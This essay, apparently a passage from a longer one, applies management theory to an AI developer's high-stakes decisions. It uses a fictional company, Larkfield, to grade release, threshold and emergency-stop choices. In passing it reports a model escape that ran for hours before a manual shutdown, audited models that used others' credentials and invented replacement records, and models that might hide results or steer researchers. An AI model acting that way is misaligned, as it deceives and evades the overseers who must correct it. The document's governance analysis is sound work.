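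Some of these gains are large. A small model, Qwen3-4B, performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini with a technique that uses more computation on each question. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools including a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Building such a system costs far less than training a frontier model, and once people know how to build one, the method spreads freely.

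Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep testing before release, and they accept that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully extend what AI can do. A developer therefore need not treat every new tool as a new model, but it needs a point at which someone decides whether a change matters. A list of decisions that ends with general release does not include one.

### A fictional developer and its register

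Larkfield is a fictional company with 1,500 employees that sells hosted access to its models. Heron, its next frontier model, is good at programming, especially at finding flaws in software. The company has a chief executive, heads of research, product, safety and security, and a board with a safety committee. The company learns that three of these people each thought another had approved staff use of Heron, so the chief executive asks for a register.

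The first draft lists one decision, general release. After going through the model's life from training onwards, Larkfield has eight. Three of them do not fall between two stages and would be easy to miss: making a minor update, waiving or lowering a safety threshold, and stopping a model in an emergency.

Larkfield grades each decision by the more harmful of the two mistakes it could make. For a release, the worse mistake is usually approving a dangerous model, since a needless delay mostly costs money. For an emergency stop, it is letting the model keep running. Larkfield bases severity on the worst outcome that well-informed staff consider credible, taking into account only the safeguards it has tested. A minor outcome is one the company can put right or pay for. A serious outcome does major harm to another organisation or to many people, and an extreme one causes deaths on a large scale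 or lasting damage to essential services.

Reversibility is full if Larkfield can restore the earlier position with little loss to anyone. It is partial if the company can prevent further harm but cannot undo the harm already done, and there is none if it can do neither. A decision gets grade A for extreme severity, B for serious and C for minor. A decision with no reversibility moves up one grade, so publishing the weights of an older model that could do serious harm would get an A. The grades and times below are invented, but a real company could fill in the same columns.

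| Decision | Reversibility | Severity | Grade | Decision window | Feedback delay | Consequence horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a frontier training run | Partial | Serious | B | 3 days | 2 weeks | 2 years |
| Deploy internally with tools | Partial | Extreme | A | 2 weeks | 5 months | 3 years |
| Give limited outside access | Partial | Serious | B | 10 days | 1 month | 1 year |
| Make a general hosted release | Partial | Extreme | A | 5 days | 6 months | 5 years |
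| Publish the weights | None | Extreme | A | 2 months | 1 year | 10 years |
| Make a minor update | Full | Minor | C | 1 day | 1 week | 3 months |
| Waive or lower a safety threshold | Partial | Extreme | A | 2 weeks | 1 year | 5 years |
| Make an emergency stop | Partial | Extreme | A | 30 minutes | 1 day | 3 years |

Five of the eight decisions get an A, but the grade measures only how bad a mistake could be. The time available to make these five decisions ranges from half an hour to two months, so a company that treated them all alike would handle most of them badly.

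The threshold decision gets an A because changing the threshold can let through every later model that would have failed the old test, and Larkfield cannot undo those launches by restoring the threshold afterwards. This may be the most surprising A, since changing a number in a document harms nobody by itself.

OpenAI uses some of the same considerations to choose which capabilities to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it tracks a capability only if the potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI puts dangers it understands less well or cannot yet measure properly, such as a model bypassing safety mechanisms, into a separate research group. That may be a sensible way to organise testing, but it would be a poor way to grade decisions, because a danger would count for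 less if nobody had worked out how to measure it. Larkfield therefore does not require a harm to be measurable before it affects the grade.

### Three times that come apart

The decision window runs from when the company knows it must decide until it no longer has a choice. The feedback delay runs from the decision until a mistake in it would be visible to someone looking for it. The consequence horizon runs from the decision until it no longer makes a material difference to anyone. People often call a decision "short-term" or "long-term" without saying which of these periods they mean.

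For an emergency stop, the time allowed for the decision is far shorter than the time its effects could last. Larkfield borrowed its 30-minute window from OpenAI. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false. If the model is copying another company's data during that half hour, the effects of letting it continue could last for years. Larkfield puts the figure at three years, more than 50,000 times as long as the window.

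Time can also run out before people agree what to do. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in the September escape, monitoring detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The 35-second stop control described in OpenAI's *Control Room* would not have cleared up that confusion, because it acts only after someone decides to intervene. Larkfield therefore notes beside each decision what happens if nobody decides in time: a suspect job stops, and a release waits.

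A general release has a longer window, but Larkfield set its length by promising customers a date five days after the final test results arrive. It could lengthen the window by moving the date, at some commercial cost, much as OpenAI gave itself more time by pausing its training runs. No company can postpone an intrusion. When a window is short, it is worth checking whether events or the company's own schedule made it short.

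Feedback delay depends partly on how often people use the model. Suppose Heron does something seriously wrong in one job in every million, and the monitors always catch it. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *N* jobs is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*N*, which reaches 95 per cent at about three million jobs. Larkfield's employees give Heron 20,000 jobs a day, so they would need about five months to reach that number. The organisations with limited access give it 100,000 a day and would need about a month.

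After general release, customers might run two million jobs a day and reach the same total in 36 hours. Larkfield still puts the feedback delay for the general release decision at six months, because a more serious mistake could take longer to show. Attackers need time to build their own tools around the model, and they don't want to be noticed.

Even the five-month figure is optimistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect and that monitors can miss them. Safeguards that block bad actions also limit what researchers learn about how the model would behave without them, and staff use a model differently from customers, so a month without an incident proves little. Larkfield can shorten the delay by searching for failures instead of waiting for them to appear. OpenAI gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to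 search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and these auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records.

The consequences of internal deployment can outlast the model. Transformer points out that internal models increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors, so a capable model could hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers in the wrong direction. If Heron writes some of the code that tests the next model, a flaw in that code could remain long after Larkfield retires Heron. Internal deployment therefore has a longer consequence horizon than limited outside access, even though no customer is involved.

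### Choosing who gets access

In 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. A register with a single yes-or-no entry for "release" could not have recorded this choice, which fell between opening the model to everyone and keeping it inside the company. Someone also had to choose the organisations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) allows for such a choice by defining deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks.

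Larkfield faces a similar choice with Heron. People who maintain hospital software could use it to find and repair flaws, but criminals could use it to find the same flaws and break in. Larkfield decides to admit 50 organisations, and 200 apply. The head of security wants to admit the maintainers of widely used software, while the head of product wants to admit the five largest customers, one of which is about to renew its contract.

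Heron's test results show what the model can do, but they cannot settle this disagreement. The choice depends on what each applicant would do with the model, how well the applicant protects its accounts, and who would suffer if it were refused access. For example, a hospital supplier without access may leave flaws unrepaired that an attacker later finds by other means. Larkfield therefore records whether to offer limited access and whom to admit as separate decisions.

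Counting organisations can also understate how many people have access. If each of the 50 gives accounts to 200 employees, 10,000 people can use the model. If Larkfield then admits ten more organisations every week, it will have 570 after a year without having decided on a general release. Larkfield sets a limit of 100 organisations, and exceeding it counts as a general release and needs the corresponding decision.

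The company also has to be able to enforce an access rule, which Anthropic could not do when it was ordered to exclude foreign nationals. Before admitting anyone, Larkfield checks that it can remove a single organisation or account.

### How grading goes wrong

Three months after release, Larkfield's product team proposes an update to Heron. The model will be able to run code on customers' machines, remember earlier sessions and use ten times as much computation on a difficult problem. The team calls the update minor because it leaves the weights unchanged. The update gets a C, one engineer has a day to review it, and Larkfield plans to spend a week watching for problems.

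The team has graded the work it did instead of what the model can now do. Goemans and colleagues give good reasons to think this mistake matters, since their examples include large gains from tools and computation alone. Most of those examples involve outsiders or research teams building on a model, so they are not direct evidence that developers misclassify their own updates. But the developer controls the same tools and computation, and it can give them to every customer at once.

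A better test is to estimate what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. Goemans and colleagues say developers increasingly use this test. Larkfield compares what a skilled attacker with $50,000 and one month could get the model to do before and after the update. It also has a rule that any new tool, permission or data source, or any doubling of the computation limit, makes an update major until tests show otherwise. The head of safety's staff apply the rule because the product team wants to release the update and so has a reason to find it minor.

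Small changes can also add up. If each of twelve monthly updates makes Heron 3 per cent better at finding flaws, it will be 43 per cent better after a year, though no single update looks important. Larkfield therefore compares every update with the last version that had a full review, not with the previous month's version.

The opposite mistake is to grade everything as major. If Larkfield sent every spelling correction to its most senior people, they would soon stop reading carefully. Developers now often update models without fully retraining them, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to keep up with these updates through automated tests, supplemented by deeper reviews. Automated tests can sort most updates, provided they cover the new tools and permissions as well as the model.

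A company can also hide a serious decision under a harmless name. Suppose a rival releases a model with weaker safeguards, and Larkfield's lawyers propose to "clarify" the company's safety framework so that Heron's successor no longer crosses a threshold. If Larkfield registers this as a document edit, the people who would have to approve a threshold change may never see it. Larkfield therefore checks the last three models' test results against both the old and new wording. If any result would lead to a different decision under the new wording, Larkfield treats the edit as a threshold change and grades it A.

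A grade can become wrong even if the people who assigned it made no mistake. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and then extended its 30-minute rule to all use of Astra with tools. The company now considered the model's existing uses riskier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessments "may take place" at any point in a model's life, including after deployment. Under Larkfield's stricter rule, each grade carries a date and the version of the model it applies to, and lapses when a new test result contradicts the evidence behind it.

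## Assigning decisions to management levels by time horizon

Larkfield's register shows how long the company has to make each decision and how long the effects could last, but not yet how senior the decision-maker should be. The psychoanalyst Elliott Jaques, who developed his theory of organisation over more than fifty years, held that the length of the tasks in a job determines how senior the job is. If the same were true of single decisions, Larkfield could assign each one to a management level by time alone.

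### A theory that began with pay

*Frequently Asked Questions* (Craddock and Koplowitz, 2005), an introduction by two of the theory's supporters, traces Jaques's ideas to a research project at the Glacier Metal Company in north London, which ran from 1948 to 1965 under the company's chairman, Wilfred Brown. Glacier kept having disputes about pay differentials. It set wages by job evaluation, which usually means scoring each job for skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions and converting the total into a rate of pay. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Crossman and Baker, 1969), a critical test of Jaques's method for the US Office of Naval Research, reports that job evaluation worked well enough in normal times but tended to fail in critical ones. Jaques gave up on it and looked for something he could measure.

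Jaques split every job into a part that the supervisor prescribes and a part left to the worker's discretion. A supervisor can easily check whether a janitor made his hourly rounds. But if she sends someone to buy a tool that she cannot specify exactly, she has to rely on the buyer's judgement. Nobody can measure judgement directly, so Jaques measured how long a person may use it before a supervisor steps in.

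In a passage from his 1956 book that appears in Bioss' *The Day of Judgement*, Jaques describes giving someone a job as handing over part of the organisation's resources, which the person can preserve or increase through good judgement or lose through bad judgement. He also noticed that people in different departments of Glacier named similar amounts as fair pay when their jobs had the same time-span. His handbook on the method, *The Use of Time-Span of Discretion to Measure the Level of Work* (Jaques, 1964), therefore covers how to measure a job and how to set its pay.

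### How an analyst measures a role

The time-span of discretion is the length of the longest task that a manager assigns to a role. A task must have an objective, a start and a target completion date. Its length is the time from the start to the target date, even if the work finishes late.

Suppose Larkfield's head of safety tells an analyst that she has given her evaluation manager three weeks to review Heron's release, four months to train two new testers, and 14 months to build a new set of cyber tests. His role has a time-span of 14 months, the length of his longest task, and that would be the same if he never reviewed a release.

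The analyst gets this information from the role's manager, because she decides what to assign. Laner and colleagues found that managers rarely think of work as a set of tasks with end dates. When asked what a subordinate does, they gave answers such as "to take care of maintenance" or "to sell our product". The analyst had to keep explaining the terms and pressing for a definite result and a date. For example, "train new operators" was too vague without the number to be trained each year and the standard they had to reach.

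Jaques had started from a different definition. His 1956 version measured the time until what he called the review point, which Laner and colleagues explain as the moment when "the accumulation of marginal departures from expected standards" would come to the manager's attention. A gross blunder would usually show much sooner. They give the example of a clerk who should check 30 to 35 invoices a day but slows down to 28 or 29. After two weeks he is 10 to 20 invoices behind, and his manager may need another week or two to be sure something is wrong. The review point is therefore about four weeks away, although each invoice takes the clerk minutes.

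Review points were laborious to find, so Jaques replaced them with target dates. He presented this as a simplification, but Laner and colleagues considered the whole revision much more radical than he admitted. Ivanov, in *Summary of Scientific Critiques of a General Theory of Managerial Hierarchy*, still uses the older idea for jobs with one task at a time, measuring them by how long the manager would take to discover substandard work. Christian (2013), in *Why Time Span of Discretion Works*, similarly describes time span as the time it takes for a decision to come "due".

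Jaques then sorted roles into levels, or strata. According to Craddock and Koplowitz, he discovered the boundaries by interviewing employees, who took problems they could not solve to someone at the next stratum up, whether or not that person was their official boss. Under the theory, a manager should be exactly one stratum above the people who report to her. The right-hand column below is an invented application to Larkfield. It puts the chief executive in Stratum V, where Saffo's *Time Span of Discretion* (2011) places the heads of small companies.

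| Stratum | Longest task in the role | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 day to 3 months | Engineers and testers |
| II | 3 months to 1 year | Team leaders |
| III | 1 to 2 years | Managers of several teams |
| IV | 2 to 5 years | Heads of research, product, safety and security |
| V | 5 to 10 years | Chief executive |
| VI | 10 to 20 years | None |
| VII | 20 to 50 years | None |
| VIII | 50 to 100 years | None |

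### How good the measurements are

The best-known evidence for the theory is the correlation between a role's time-span and the pay its holder considers fair. Craddock and Koplowitz report an average correlation of 0.89 over nine studies and dissertations, so in a typical study the two measures would share about four-fifths of their variation (0.89² ≈ 0.79). They also mention more than 100 such studies for private companies in 25 countries, but the companies keep them confidential.

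A correlation this high shows that people expect more pay for jobs with longer tasks. It supports the theory less than it seems to, because in a sample that runs from the shop floor to the top office, almost anything that increases with rank will correlate with fair pay. Laner and colleagues also looked at graphs from Jaques's collaborators and found that answers varied most at the bottom of the hierarchy. They inferred that wage earners wanted pay to reflect other things too, such as physical effort and qualifications. Glacier's workers refused to let time-span replace their negotiated wage rates. None of this evidence concerns whether companies make better decisions when they follow the strata, which matters more for Larkfield.

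Many of the supporting studies come from people with a stake in the theory. Jaques co-wrote *Senior Leadership Performance Requirements at the Executive Level* (Jaques, Clement and colleagues, 1986), a US Army study based on interviews with 68 top generals and civilian officials. *Organization Design, Levels of Work & Human Capability*, an executive guide by supporters of the theory, cites the Army research as having validated the time-spans of the top four levels. *Time for the organization* (Borg, 2005), a master's thesis, also supports the theory, but Borg studied five clients of a consultancy founded to sell it and chose the five himself. The doctoral students whose work Ivanov cites had less to gain. So did John Isaac, a British researcher who worked independently of Jaques, but he tested people's abilities and did not measure roles.

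Two other studies had less tidy results. Gould, in *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries*, measured 37 positions in four library departments and found time-spans from two weeks to 18 months. These fit the first three strata, but the levels overlapped. Lucas and Markessini (1993), in *Senior Leadership in a Changing World Order*, interviewed 74 one- and two-star generals for the Army institute that had employed two of Jaques's co-authors. The work generally became more complex with rank, though some junior posts were more demanding than senior ones.

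Laner and colleagues, who had no product to sell, spent 18 months trying out the method in several industrial plants in the San Francisco Bay Area. They also drew on other researchers' data. At each plant, they first learned how it worked, then taught its managers the definitions, and then worked with each manager to list the tasks in every role below the manager's own.

They confirmed that the method produces a real measurement, in ordinary units of time, and does not depend on an analyst's rating. Its precision was moderate. The rounding Jaques allowed in his handbook already amounts to an error of about 20 per cent either way, so a role measured at 12 months could be anywhere from under 10 months to over 14, and could fall on either side of the boundary between Strata II and III.

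Competent analysts who measured the same jobs sometimes differed by more than that, especially for wage earners, but they agreed much more closely on senior roles. Laner and colleagues give no coefficient for the agreement, which makes it hard to compare time-span with job evaluation. For job evaluation, they cite correlations between 0.89 and 0.97 from an earlier comparison of several companies' schemes.

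Relying on the single longest task also means that missing one task can distort the result. In one case from Jaques's handbook, a plant manager had tasks of two, three and five years, all involving planning, new equipment and extensions. Laner and colleagues found no task longer than about 18 months in the actual running of a plant. An interview could easily miss the planning, because it takes up little of such a manager's time, and the measured level would then be at least 70 per cent too low. On Jaques's scale, missing all three planning tasks would move the job from Stratum V to Stratum III.

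Laner and colleagues still rated time-span a valuable tool for analysing organisations, since nothing else could compare managerial jobs on one scale up to the top. They thought it less promising for setting wages. They also preferred the earlier version, which required the analyst to check the manager's list of tasks against the job-holder's own account and gave a range instead of a single figure. They called the later version's reliability questionable.

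### Eight decisions on three clocks

Jaques measured jobs, so Larkfield has to extend the theory to decisions. It could treat each decision as a task and measure how long the review takes. The review of Heron's general release takes three weeks, including about two weeks of final tests and the five-day decision window, which puts the decision in Stratum I, among the engineers. Every other review in the register takes less than three months, so those decisions also fall in Stratum I. By this rule, an engineer could publish a model's weights, even though the effects might last ten years.

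A defender of the theory can't argue that the release review belongs at a higher level because it is difficult. Christian (2004), in *Time Span of Discretion Matters, and not Complexity*, reports that Harald Solaas, who had worked with Jaques, recalled him absolutely refusing to measure the size of a role by the problems its holder had to handle.

A better answer is that the review is one step in a longer task. If the head of product has two years to bring Heron to market and make it profitable, the release is part of a two-year task and belongs in Stratum IV. But then the level depends on how a manager chooses to define the task. Defining it this way also lets the person who proposes the launch approve it, which Fama and Jensen's separation of management from control is meant to prevent.

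The closest equivalent in the register to Jaques's earlier definition is the feedback delay, the time before a mistake in the decision would show. For a general release this is six months, which puts the decision in Stratum II. Larkfield could also use the consequence horizon of five years, which puts it in Stratum V. The same release would therefore belong to an engineer, a team leader or the chief executive, depending on which measure Larkfield uses.

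| Decision | Level by feedback delay | Level by consequence horizon | Lowest level Larkfield accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a frontier training run | I (2 weeks) | IV (2 years) | Department head |
| Deploy internally with tools | II (5 months) | IV (3 years) | Chief executive |
| Give limited outside access | I (1 month) | III (1 year) | Department head |
| Make a general hosted release | II (6 months) | V (5 years) | Chief executive |
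| Publish the weights | III (1 year) | VI (10 years) | Chief executive |
| Make a minor update | I (1 week) | II (3 months) | Engineer |
| Waive or lower a safety threshold | III (1 year) | V (5 years) | Chief executive |
| Make an emergency stop | I (1 day) | IV (3 years) | Engineer on duty |

The consequence horizon at first seems to give the most sensible levels, but it fails badly for the emergency stop, because an engineer would have to find a department head before a 30-minute window runs out. It works well in the other rows largely because the decisions in this register with long effects tend to be the dangerous ones. The choice of a file format can also bind a company for ten years, but nobody would take it to the board. Jaques did not measure how long consequences last, and both his definitions end the period much earlier, either at the target date or when the manager notices that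 the work is poor.

Feedback delay is easier to defend because it measures how long a decision-maker's judgement goes uncorrected, which is what Jaques set out to measure. It is also close to the version of his method that Laner and colleagues trusted more. Larkfield can estimate it from the number of jobs its models run and the failures its monitors catch, whereas nobody can check a ten-year consequence horizon for years.

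Even so, a decision's time horizon can only set the minimum management level for it. The slow clerk does a little more damage each day, so the damage stays small if his manager notices within a month. A model may do its worst damage on the first day, when a single attacker uses it. Noticing a mistake also helps only if the company can then do something about it. If Larkfield publishes weights and discovers a dangerous flaw a week later, finding it that soon helps almost not at all.

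Larkfield therefore treats the level set by feedback delay as a minimum, which the grade can raise. A grade B decision goes to a department head or higher, and a grade A decision goes to the chief executive unless the window is too short to reach her. The last column of the table shows the results. Feedback delay doesn't raise any of these decisions above the level set by its grade. It decides the level only for the minor update, which it assigns to the lowest level of the company, so the theory adds almost nothing to the register as a way of choosing levels.

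A decision's time horizon is more useful for setting how long people should answer for it than for choosing which management level makes it. Larkfield writes a review date beside each decider's name, based on how long the decision's results take to appear. The chief executive has to account for a general release after six months, by which time a serious mistake should have shown, and a department head has to account for a training run after two weeks. Without these dates, the company would probably judge a release by its first week of sales.

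The theory also suggests a way to shorten a decision's time-span. Craddock and Koplowitz note that a manager who checks someone's work more closely in effect shortens the time-span of that person's role. They mean this as a warning against meddling, but Larkfield could use the effect deliberately. If auditors searching for failures could cut the feedback delay of internal deployment from five months to six weeks, the floor would drop from a team leader to an engineer. The decision would still go to the chief executive because of its grade until Larkfield had evidence that it could also contain the harm.

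Edward Crossman, who co-wrote the Navy study, proposed measuring responsibility in money as well as time. His measure is the total value of the staff time, equipment and supplies that a person may commit before a superior checks how well they are using them. Laner and colleagues liked the idea because it counts every activity, so it cannot miss the one long task. A frontier training run would rank very high on this measure, but publishing a finished model's weights would rank near the bottom because it takes hardly any staff time or equipment. The measure counts the resources the company commits, not the harm from a bad release, most of which would fall on other people.

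### Whether long-horizon decisions belong at the top

Although the strata don't transfer well to single decisions, the broader claim behind them might still be right. Larkfield's head of product is responsible for Heron until its successor replaces it, perhaps ten months later. If Heron wrote faulty code for testing that successor, the damage would come after her responsibility had ended. The chief executive is responsible for both models, so she has the most reason of any manager to care about an effect that outlasts a product cycle and spreads from one department to another.

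The Army interviews provide some evidence that senior jobs involve looking further ahead. Jaques and colleagues found that three-star generals commonly worked with an outlook of 12 to 15 years, and some three- and four-star generals wanted the Army as a whole to look 20 to 25 years ahead. Officers of two-star rank and below were more concerned with running their organisations.

However, a general's post is unusual, and how far ahead a chief executive looks depends on how her board judges her. MVC Associates International (2004), a consultancy, recommended in a submission to Ontario's securities regulator that boards disclose the time horizon over which they hold the chief executive to account. If Larkfield's board judges its chief executive only on the next two quarters, classifying her job as Stratum V will not make her look further ahead.

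She may also have the most money at stake. Suppose Larkfield is worth $10 billion, the chief executive owns 5 per cent of it, and a tester has shares worth $400,000. If cancelling a release cut the company's value by a tenth, she would lose $50 million and the tester would lose $40,000. Saffo mentions that companies give senior executives longer-term rewards such as stock options, which Jaques took as a sign that companies implicitly recognise differences in time horizon. Such rewards may well make an executive think further ahead about the share price, but they give her much less reason to think about people who own no shares.

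Moving the decision down the hierarchy would not remove the financial conflict of interest. A tester with $40,000 at stake may need it for the deposit on a house, and the chief executive can dismiss him if he says no. The chief executive's own stake is a good reason to have someone outside the chain of command check the decision, at whatever level the company makes it.

A long-horizon job also doesn't make its holder good at predicting the future. Time-span measures how far ahead a manager sets someone's targets, and a person can work towards a ten-year target with a mistaken idea of what the world will be like by then. The Army researchers recorded how far ahead generals said they looked, which doesn't show whether earlier generals had been right. Jaques acknowledged the uncertainty in another passage that Bioss reproduces, writing that people judge that an action will achieve what they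 want, "but we are not sure, and only time will tell".

His supporters would reply that the theory expects foresight only from people whose capability matches their role. Ivanov predicts that if a chief executive's capability is one stratum below her role, the company will lose people, dismiss her or shrink to her level. Saffo's summary doesn't separate the role from the person's capability, and treats time-span as a trait of the person. The theory's case for having senior managers decide depends heavily on whether anyone can measure that trait.

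AI also changes much faster than an army or a metal company. In August 2026 it took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold to declaring that it had. An executive's five-year plan, even an excellent one, could have been badly out of date within the month. The people running the tests would have noticed first, and few of them would be above Stratum III.

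Despite the pace of change, the effects of a decision last, and stolen or published weights will still be in circulation in ten years. Larkfield can deal with both the pace and the lasting effects by having its senior people set the safety thresholds in advance and having people close to the model apply them to the latest results. Setting thresholds is the part of the work where a long outlook is most useful, and doing it in advance leaves time to think about the long run.

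Even there, senior people may have less control than the organisation chart suggests. Generals told Jaques and colleagues that large staffs had junior officers write the first draft of even the most important strategic and policy work. The seniors then found it hard to escape the draft's framing of the problem, and many of the resulting papers were too narrow. If an engineer at Larkfield drafts the new threshold and chooses which tests it refers to, the chief executive may end up adjusting a number in a rule whose main features the engineer has already settled.

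## Placing decisions with the people who have the knowledge

The engineer who drafts Larkfield's new threshold has influence over it because he understands the tests and the chief executive doesn't. Some economists would let people like him make the decision as well as draft it. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners would decide badly because they could never collect what people on the spot know, such as which machine is idle or which freighter is leaving half empty. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) applied his argument to decisions within companies.

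Jensen and Meckling, like Fama and Jensen, call knowledge specific when it is hard to pass on and general when it is easy to pass on, as prices and quantities are. A machine operator's familiarity with the quirks of one machine is specific. So is scientific knowledge, because the person receiving it has to understand it well enough to act on it, which takes more than buying a physics textbook. A company that wants decisions made by people with the relevant knowledge can pass that knowledge to whoever has the authority to decide, or give the authority to someone who already has the knowledge.

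### What each move costs

A summary is easier to pass on than the full knowledge behind it because it leaves most of the detail out. The total empty space on all the freighters in a port is easy to report, but nobody can use that figure to load a particular ship. Suppose that Heron refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests in a test, and that every failure concerns the same kind of hospital equipment. The chief executive can easily understand the percentage, but it doesn't show what the failures have in common, and an attacker would care only about the failures.

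Jensen and Meckling also point out that nobody knows in advance which fact will be crucial. After something goes wrong, it is often obvious that someone could have passed on that fact in a sentence. But to be sure of including it, the team would have had to pass on hundreds of others, most of which the chief executive would never need.

Delegation is costly too, because people lower in the company have aims of their own. Jensen and Meckling's agency costs include both what the company spends on controls and incentives and the losses that remain despite them. Suppose poor information in one kind of decision costs Larkfield $10 million a year if the chief executive decides, $5 million if a department head does and $3 million if a team leader does. Conflicting aims cost nothing at the top, $2 million at the department head's level and $6 million at the team leader's. The totals are $10 million,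 $7 million and $9 million, so the department head should decide, even though the team leader knows more.

This doesn't always favour moving decisions down. Specific knowledge exists at every level, and the chief executive may be the only person who knows what a government official told her in confidence. The cost of conflicting aims is zero at the top only because Jensen and Meckling measure everyone else's aims against the chief executive's. If Larkfield also counted harm to outsiders, the cost would start above zero, and moving a decision up to her would not remove it.

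A company can also refer only some of its problems to specialists. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, modelled a hierarchy in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and specialised problem solvers deal with the rarer or harder ones. This arrangement suits a company that finds it costly to match each problem with someone who can solve it. Suppose Larkfield's engineers face 1,000 questions about updates in a year and can settle 900. A team leader settles another 80, leaving 20 for the head of safety. She can spend a day on each, which she couldn't do with all 1,000.

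*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reports that early empirical work has confirmed many of the main implications of knowledge-hierarchy models. The survey covers subjects such as wages, productivity and trade, so it is only indirect evidence about safety decisions. Two of the models' assumptions matter a great deal here: people must recognise the problems they cannot solve, and those they turn to must know more about them. At an AI developer, the person who knows most about a strange test result may be a junior specialist, and sending it to the chief executive would then move it to someone who knows less. Hard technical questions should go to whoever can answer them, whatever that person's rank.

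### When giving up authority pays

Larkfield's safety team might study Heron harder if the team's findings determined whether it was released. Aghion and Tirole included this possibility in the model they used to distinguish formal from real authority.

Let *B* be the benefit to the chief executive of the option she would choose if she understood all the options. As before, *E* is the chance that she knows enough to judge, and *e* is the chance that her subordinates do. Here *E* is 0.3 and *e*, for the safety team, is 0.8. She and the team prefer the same option with probability *α*, here 0.9. If they differ, the team's favourite is worth nothing to her. All the figures are invented.

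If the chief executive has the authority, she relies on the team only when she is uninformed, and its recommendation is then right for her nine times in ten. If the team has the authority, it picks its own favourite whenever it is informed, and otherwise takes her suggestion if she has one. The results below are shares of *B*, with nothing subtracted for anyone's time.

| Arrangement | Formula | Sum | Share of *B* |
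|---|---|---|---|
| Authority at the top | *E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.804 |
| Delegation | *e* × *α* + (1 − *e*) × *E* | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Delegation, with *e* at 0.95 | *e* × *α* + (1 − *e*) × *E* | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 | 0.87 |

The first two results are close because who has authority matters only when both sides are informed and disagree. This happens with probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024, which equals the difference between the two results.

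Delegation is better if it raises the team's chance of being informed above 0.84, and clearly better at 0.95. However, a team that studied equally hard without authority would bring the chief executive about 0.90. Delegation is therefore better only if having authority makes the team learn more.

In the model, delegation may add little to the team's incentive to learn. If the chief executive keeps the authority, the team's knowledge makes a difference only in the 70 per cent of cases in which she is uninformed. With delegation it always makes a difference, but in the other 30 per cent of cases an uninformed team could have relied on her instead. If her favourite option gives the team 0.9 of the benefit it would get from its own favourite, the reward for learning rises only from 0.70 of that full benefit to 0.73 (1 − 0.9 × 0.3). The reward rises further if she starts reading less, as the model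 predicts, and reaches 1 if she stops reading altogether. Even then, delegation would yield 0.855 if the team were informed 95 per cent of the time. Whether a safety team would respond this strongly is an empirical question, and people who already care about preventing a disaster may work just as hard without the authority.

The effect of delegating authority also depends on who receives it. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who already knows of a project that is good for him and bad for his superior. Giving him authority may make him investigate less, because he can choose that project without doing any work. Larkfield's head of product is in a similar position if she expects a launch to meet her sales target whatever the test results. Aghion and Tirole propose excluding the harmful project in advance or adding a veto that applies in certain conditions.

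They also show how a superior who knows very little can still use her authority. If some options would harm her, and the evidence is "hard", meaning she can check it as soon as she sees it, she can refuse every proposal until the team shows her evidence that rules out the harm. She can do this without understanding Heron, as long as she or someone she trusts can check the evidence.

The team may not want to help her understand. In the model, a subordinate gains from informing his superior only if her favourite is worth more to him than his own chance of being informed and getting his way. Larkfield's team would help, because her favourite is worth 0.9 to it and its own chance is worth 0.8. If her favourite were worth only 0.7, the team would do better not to inform her, because once informed she could overrule it.

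### Experts on the spot

In an emergency there may be no time to pass the knowledge to the person who normally decides. Research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents, describes a practice called deference to expertise, in which a decision during a crisis passes to the person who knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. On US aircraft carriers, for example, even junior deck crew can halt a landing.

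*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) uses fire commanders to show how experts can decide so fast. The commanders usually thought of only one option, drawn from patterns they had learned over more than a decade, although Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if they saw a flaw.

Experts of this kind often cannot explain what they know. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first they couldn't describe how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers turned these into a course for new nurses, so the knowledge could be passed on, but only after a good deal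 of work.

The carriers and fire companies are an encouraging example for an emergency stop, but researchers chose to study high-reliability organisations because they had few accidents, which makes it hard to tell whether deference to expertise caused the good record. Trained people on the spot can also make mistakes under time pressure, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner. Carrier and fire crews repeat the same operations constantly, whereas Larkfield's duty engineers may go a year without a real emergency, so the engineers would need regular drills before anyone could call them experts in stopping a model.

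### The night before the *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how a warning about the seals had failed to reach the people who decided to launch.

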